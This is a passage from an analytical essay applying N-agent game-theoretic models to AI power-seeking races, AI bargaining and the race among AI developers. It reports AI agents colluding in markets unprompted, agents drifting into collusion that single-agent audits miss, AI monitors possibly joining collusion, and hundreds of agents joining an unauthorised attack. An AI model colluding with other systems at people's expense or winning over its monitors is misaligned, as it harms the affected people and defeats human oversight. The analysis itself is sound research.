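Rivals can reduce or remove the gain from seeking power, which is part of why Tarsney doubts that convergence predicts much in a world of many powers. Suppose each of the other *N* − 1 agents resists an acquisition, reducing its gain *g* by *r*. The acquiring agent then gains only *g* − (*N* − 1)*r*. With *g* at 10 and 17 rivals, an *r* of about 0.59 removes the incentive. With this resistance, a larger group makes restraint more likely, whereas in the original model it only made the result worse.

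But agents also lose something by resisting. An agent that would lose 1 from another's acquisition will give up at most 1 to prevent it, and would rather leave the job to others. Resistance also requires the ability to watch rivals, block them or retaliate. These abilities are kinds of power, so a group might avoid one race by starting another. Rivalry is therefore most likely to deter open, drastic moves, and less likely to stop agents from quietly accumulating smaller advantages.

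*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the assumption that racing is in a racer's own interest. Supporters of racing often treat the choice facing rival powers as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the dominant strategy. The paper argues that they underestimate the risks, may overestimate the benefits, and overlook the chance that racing will provoke a rival to race too. As with the passes for the bridge, an agent should hold back if its own move is likely enough to prompt everyone else's. In the *N*-agent model with 18 agents, the chance of this must be above 10/17. With only two agents, even the certainty of a response would not deter either of them unless *h* was greater than *g*. So the objection that racing may provoke a rival is strongest when the rival's response would do serious harm.

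Capable AI systems might also negotiate an end to such a race. In the race among 18 agents, each ends up at −7 instead of zero, so a deal that stopped the race would leave them better off by 126 in total. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help resolve conflicts by considering more possible agreements, monitoring whether the parties keep them, and mediating. New forms of commitment, such as programs that can read one another's code, might let AI systems make promises that people could not.

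It is uncertain whether AI systems would manage to reach a deal. Hammond and colleagues identify two major causes of costly conflict: uncertainty about what others will do and the inability to commit credibly to an agreement. They say that many of the results on how AI systems could overcome these problems are still very theoretical. They also warn that the incentives behind a conflict can lead people to adopt AI to win it. More capable systems may face harder problems, just as adults can stop children fighting but still get into conflicts themselves. If the first acquisition is irreversible, the agents have to reach a deal before it happens, which means trusting one another before any of them has had a chance to prove trustworthy.

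Racing may itself make this harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an all-out race would leave less time for alignment work, make it harder for rivals such as the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and promote secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, which seems to conflict with this, but the teams in their model have no agreement to keep, so they learn only how close their rivals are. Parties to an agreement need information to check that the others are keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

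### An escape at people's expense

If AI systems did learn to bargain, people might not be included in the agreement. Suppose that each acquisition by one of the 18 agents also lowers the payoff of each of a thousand people by 1. The agents could agree that none of them will acquire the capability. Each agent would then get zero, and the people would lose nothing.

But the agents could do better for themselves by agreeing to acquire the capability without using it against one another. Each would then gain the full 10, and the people would still lose 18,000 in total. The losses the agents caused each other had given them a reason to want the race stopped, and without those losses only the people would have such a reason. A Braess-type loss among AI systems can therefore protect people to some extent, and better coordination among the systems could remove that protection.

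*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in markets. It cites studies in which AI agents divided up goods among themselves or reduced competition without being told to. The paper argues that agents which seem aligned when tested alone can drift into collusion as they interact, and that audits of single agents would miss this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had joined an attack that nobody had authorised.

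Pierucci and colleagues propose changing the agents' payoffs through monitoring, rewards and sanctions, rather than relying only on the goals they acquire in training. In the *N*-agent model, a penalty greater than *g* stops each agent from acquiring the capability, whatever the others do. The penalty works whether the agents are racing or colluding, because it does not depend on their losing anything to one another. But someone must detect each acquisition and impose the penalty. AI monitors may be able to join the collusion, so this approach still needs overseers whom the other agents cannot win over.

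### The companies that build AI

AI developers are already in a race of this kind with each other. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

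Armstrong and colleagues' model has a similar condition. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to full safety. If *e* is 1, a team that leads by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that leads by 0.1 chooses only 0.1. A developer can recognise a danger and still conclude that pausing makes sense only when it is far enough ahead.

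Public calls to slow down followed, including the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The other two steps require rivals to act too. A company loses little ground in the race by accepting evaluators, but could lose much more by slowing down alone.

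Later that month, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit called it voluntary and legally unenforceable. By November, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* had applied a model of the race to the accord. The model separates three reasons for racing: impatience for the benefits, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Auditors could help companies check on one another, which might make a later agreement easier to keep. But in the *N*-agent model, a promise with no penalty for breaking it leaves *g* unchanged.

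The developers' race is evidence that recognising a shared danger does not remove the individual incentive to continue, but it is much weaker evidence about how AI systems would behave. Companies face competitors and have investors and governments to satisfy, and a company may also continue because it believes the world will be safer if it stays in the lead. AI systems might be copies of one another, or able to read one another's code, which could make cooperation easier. They might also care less than people do about a disaster that harms only people, which would give them less reason to slow down than the companies that built them.
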